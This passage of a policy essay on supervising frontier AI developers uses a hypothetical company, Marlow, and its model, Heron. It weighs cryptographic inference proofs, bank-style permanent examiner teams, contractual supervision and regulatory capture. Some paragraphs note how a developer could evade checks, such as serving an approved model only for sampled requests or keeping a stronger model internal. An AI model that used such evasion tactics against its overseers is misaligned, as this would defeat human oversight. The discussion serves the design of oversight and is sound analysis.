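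The examiners would have to choose the sample of requests after Heron had answered them, because otherwise Marlow could use the approved model only for those requests. They would also have to record the commitment during the 30-day review so they could compare later proofs with the model they had tested. A proof would not show whether Marlow had weakened the separate filters that block dangerous requests.

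The software also needs more scrutiny before anyone relies on it in a dispute. Pogorelec says the team does not promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code all match. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues are working on proofs that need less computation for the same problem (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, 2026).

More simply, a custodian could rerun the prompts behind a sample of Heron's public answers on its sealed copy and see whether the answers matched. Marlow would have to use settings that made the answers repeatable, since small differences between computers can change a model's output. The sealed copy would remain useful for this check long after the 30 days had ended.

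Governments may need similar checks on one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of states that want to verify that others evaluate the risks of powerful models before deploying them widely. A government would be even less willing than Marlow to hand its weights to a foreign inspector, so a proof that keeps the weights hidden would be especially useful.

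### Should AI supervision copy bank supervision?

Wills would make supervision compulsory for the most advanced developers. A law would bar them from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accepted a supervisor. The supervisor would start with regular reports and could then ask for more documents or observe internal meetings. If it found a serious risk, it could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Under such a law, Marlow could not refuse the 30-day review without giving up work on models like Heron.

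Wills does not think the proposal's drawbacks, including the risk that supervisors will attract hackers, are reasons to reject it. With in-place review, a supervisor would not hold the weights, which are the most valuable target, but it would still accumulate documents about how each developer protected its models. Those documents could help a hacker steal the weights from the developer, so the supervisor would need to leave the most sensitive security documents in place too.

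Supervision may also need to last longer than thirty days. Marlow could change Heron after the examiners left, or use a more capable model inside the company and never release it. Bank supervisors address a similar problem by assigning permanent teams to the biggest banks. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

A permanent team of examiners assigned to Marlow could read frequent reports, get to know its staff and investigate anything surprising. The team would be harder to fool than an inspector who arrived on a known date with a known list of tests. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a government could afford such teams. Covering five developers with teams the size of the Federal Reserve's would take 75 to 100 examiners. The examiners could do much of the work remotely and visit the developer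 when they needed to study the weights.

*Who Can Say No?*, the October 2026 paper on control of frontier AI, proposes starting with a contract and passing a law later. Each developer would accept an independent team with the same access as an employee. All participating developers would pay into a common fund, so that none directly paid its own supervisor. The team would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the company's board and finally to an independent body, with a deadline at each step.

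The contract would also let the supervisor stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. These powers would take effect only after a set number of developers had signed, so that the first to join would not have to slow down alone. In the 30-day review, they would give the examiners a way to respond if they found Heron dangerous and Marlow still wanted to release it.

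The paper acknowledges that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a company facing an expensive stop might withdraw or move the work elsewhere. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

A contract could cover breach notices, deletion and what the supervisor may publish, but it could not create a FOIA exemption, a new crime or a privilege that applies in other people's lawsuits. Supervisors working under a contract should examine Heron where it is already held, because the legal protections for a separate copy would be weaker than those Congress could eventually give a public regulator.

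*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a body that the industry would fund and a government agency would oversee. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors. Developers could also lend their research and safety staff to the committees that write the audit rules. This would bring in expertise, but the body would be a poor place to keep Heron's weights, because Marlow would be handing its most valuable secret to an organisation partly run by its competitors.

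Mitch and colleagues compared seven American systems for enforcing security standards. They think government-enforced rules would probably achieve the most security and compliance but also burden industry the most. They expect an industry-led certificate to be weaker, partly because strict requirements could discourage companies from joining. Developers with poor security would have the most to lose from strict requirements, so they would probably be among the least likely to join.

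### Capture, pay and scarce experts

Bank supervision is a flawed model. Tarullo (2026) notes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that the three banks that regulators closed in spring 2023 were the second, third and fourth largest to fail in US history by nominal assets. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, concedes that supervisors sometimes have limited accountability but argues that they often use their power effectively. Supervisors' successes are hard to count because banks that stay open rarely attract attention.

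Capture, in which a regulator starts to favour the companies it oversees, is harder to notice when the evidence is secret. An examiner might go easy on Marlow in the hope of a job there, or might come to see risks the way Marlow's staff do. In-place review could make the second kind of capture worse, because examiners would spend their days among the company's employees. Gyges raises a similar concern about METR, which acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

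Anthropic accepts that evaluators need independence as well as expertise, and says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate. That is a sensible minimum, but an evaluator could still be hoping for a job at the company later.

Pay makes the problem harder. Wills suggests that an agency could pay less than the industry and still attract people by offering public service and real authority. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* describes an industry-funded body that could pay market wages. Its supporters answer worries about capture by pointing out that AI companies already influence policy through lobbying that the public cannot easily see. The point is fair, but it is a weak reason to give the companies seats on their supervisor's board. A compulsory levy could fund good salaries without giving developers control.

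Expertise may be scarcer than money. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and urges governments to build up staff and skills quickly. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If the regulator assigned people who did not understand Heron, it would learn little even with the weights in its own building.

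An agency that held a copy of Heron would have to hire people who could test the model and people who could defend it against foreign intelligence services, and both are scarce. If the agency reviewed the model in place instead, it could spend more of its budget on testing. It would still need some security experts to judge whether Marlow was protecting the model properly.

The usual remedies for capture can also spread secrets. Supervisors can rotate examiners between companies at least every five years to keep them from getting too close to any one company. But an examiner who moved from Marlow to its nearest rival would know how Marlow had trained Heron. The regulator could assign examiners to other work for a year between companies, after which much of what they knew would have lost its commercial value. With fewer than 100 examiners for the whole industry, though, it might struggle to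 spare them.
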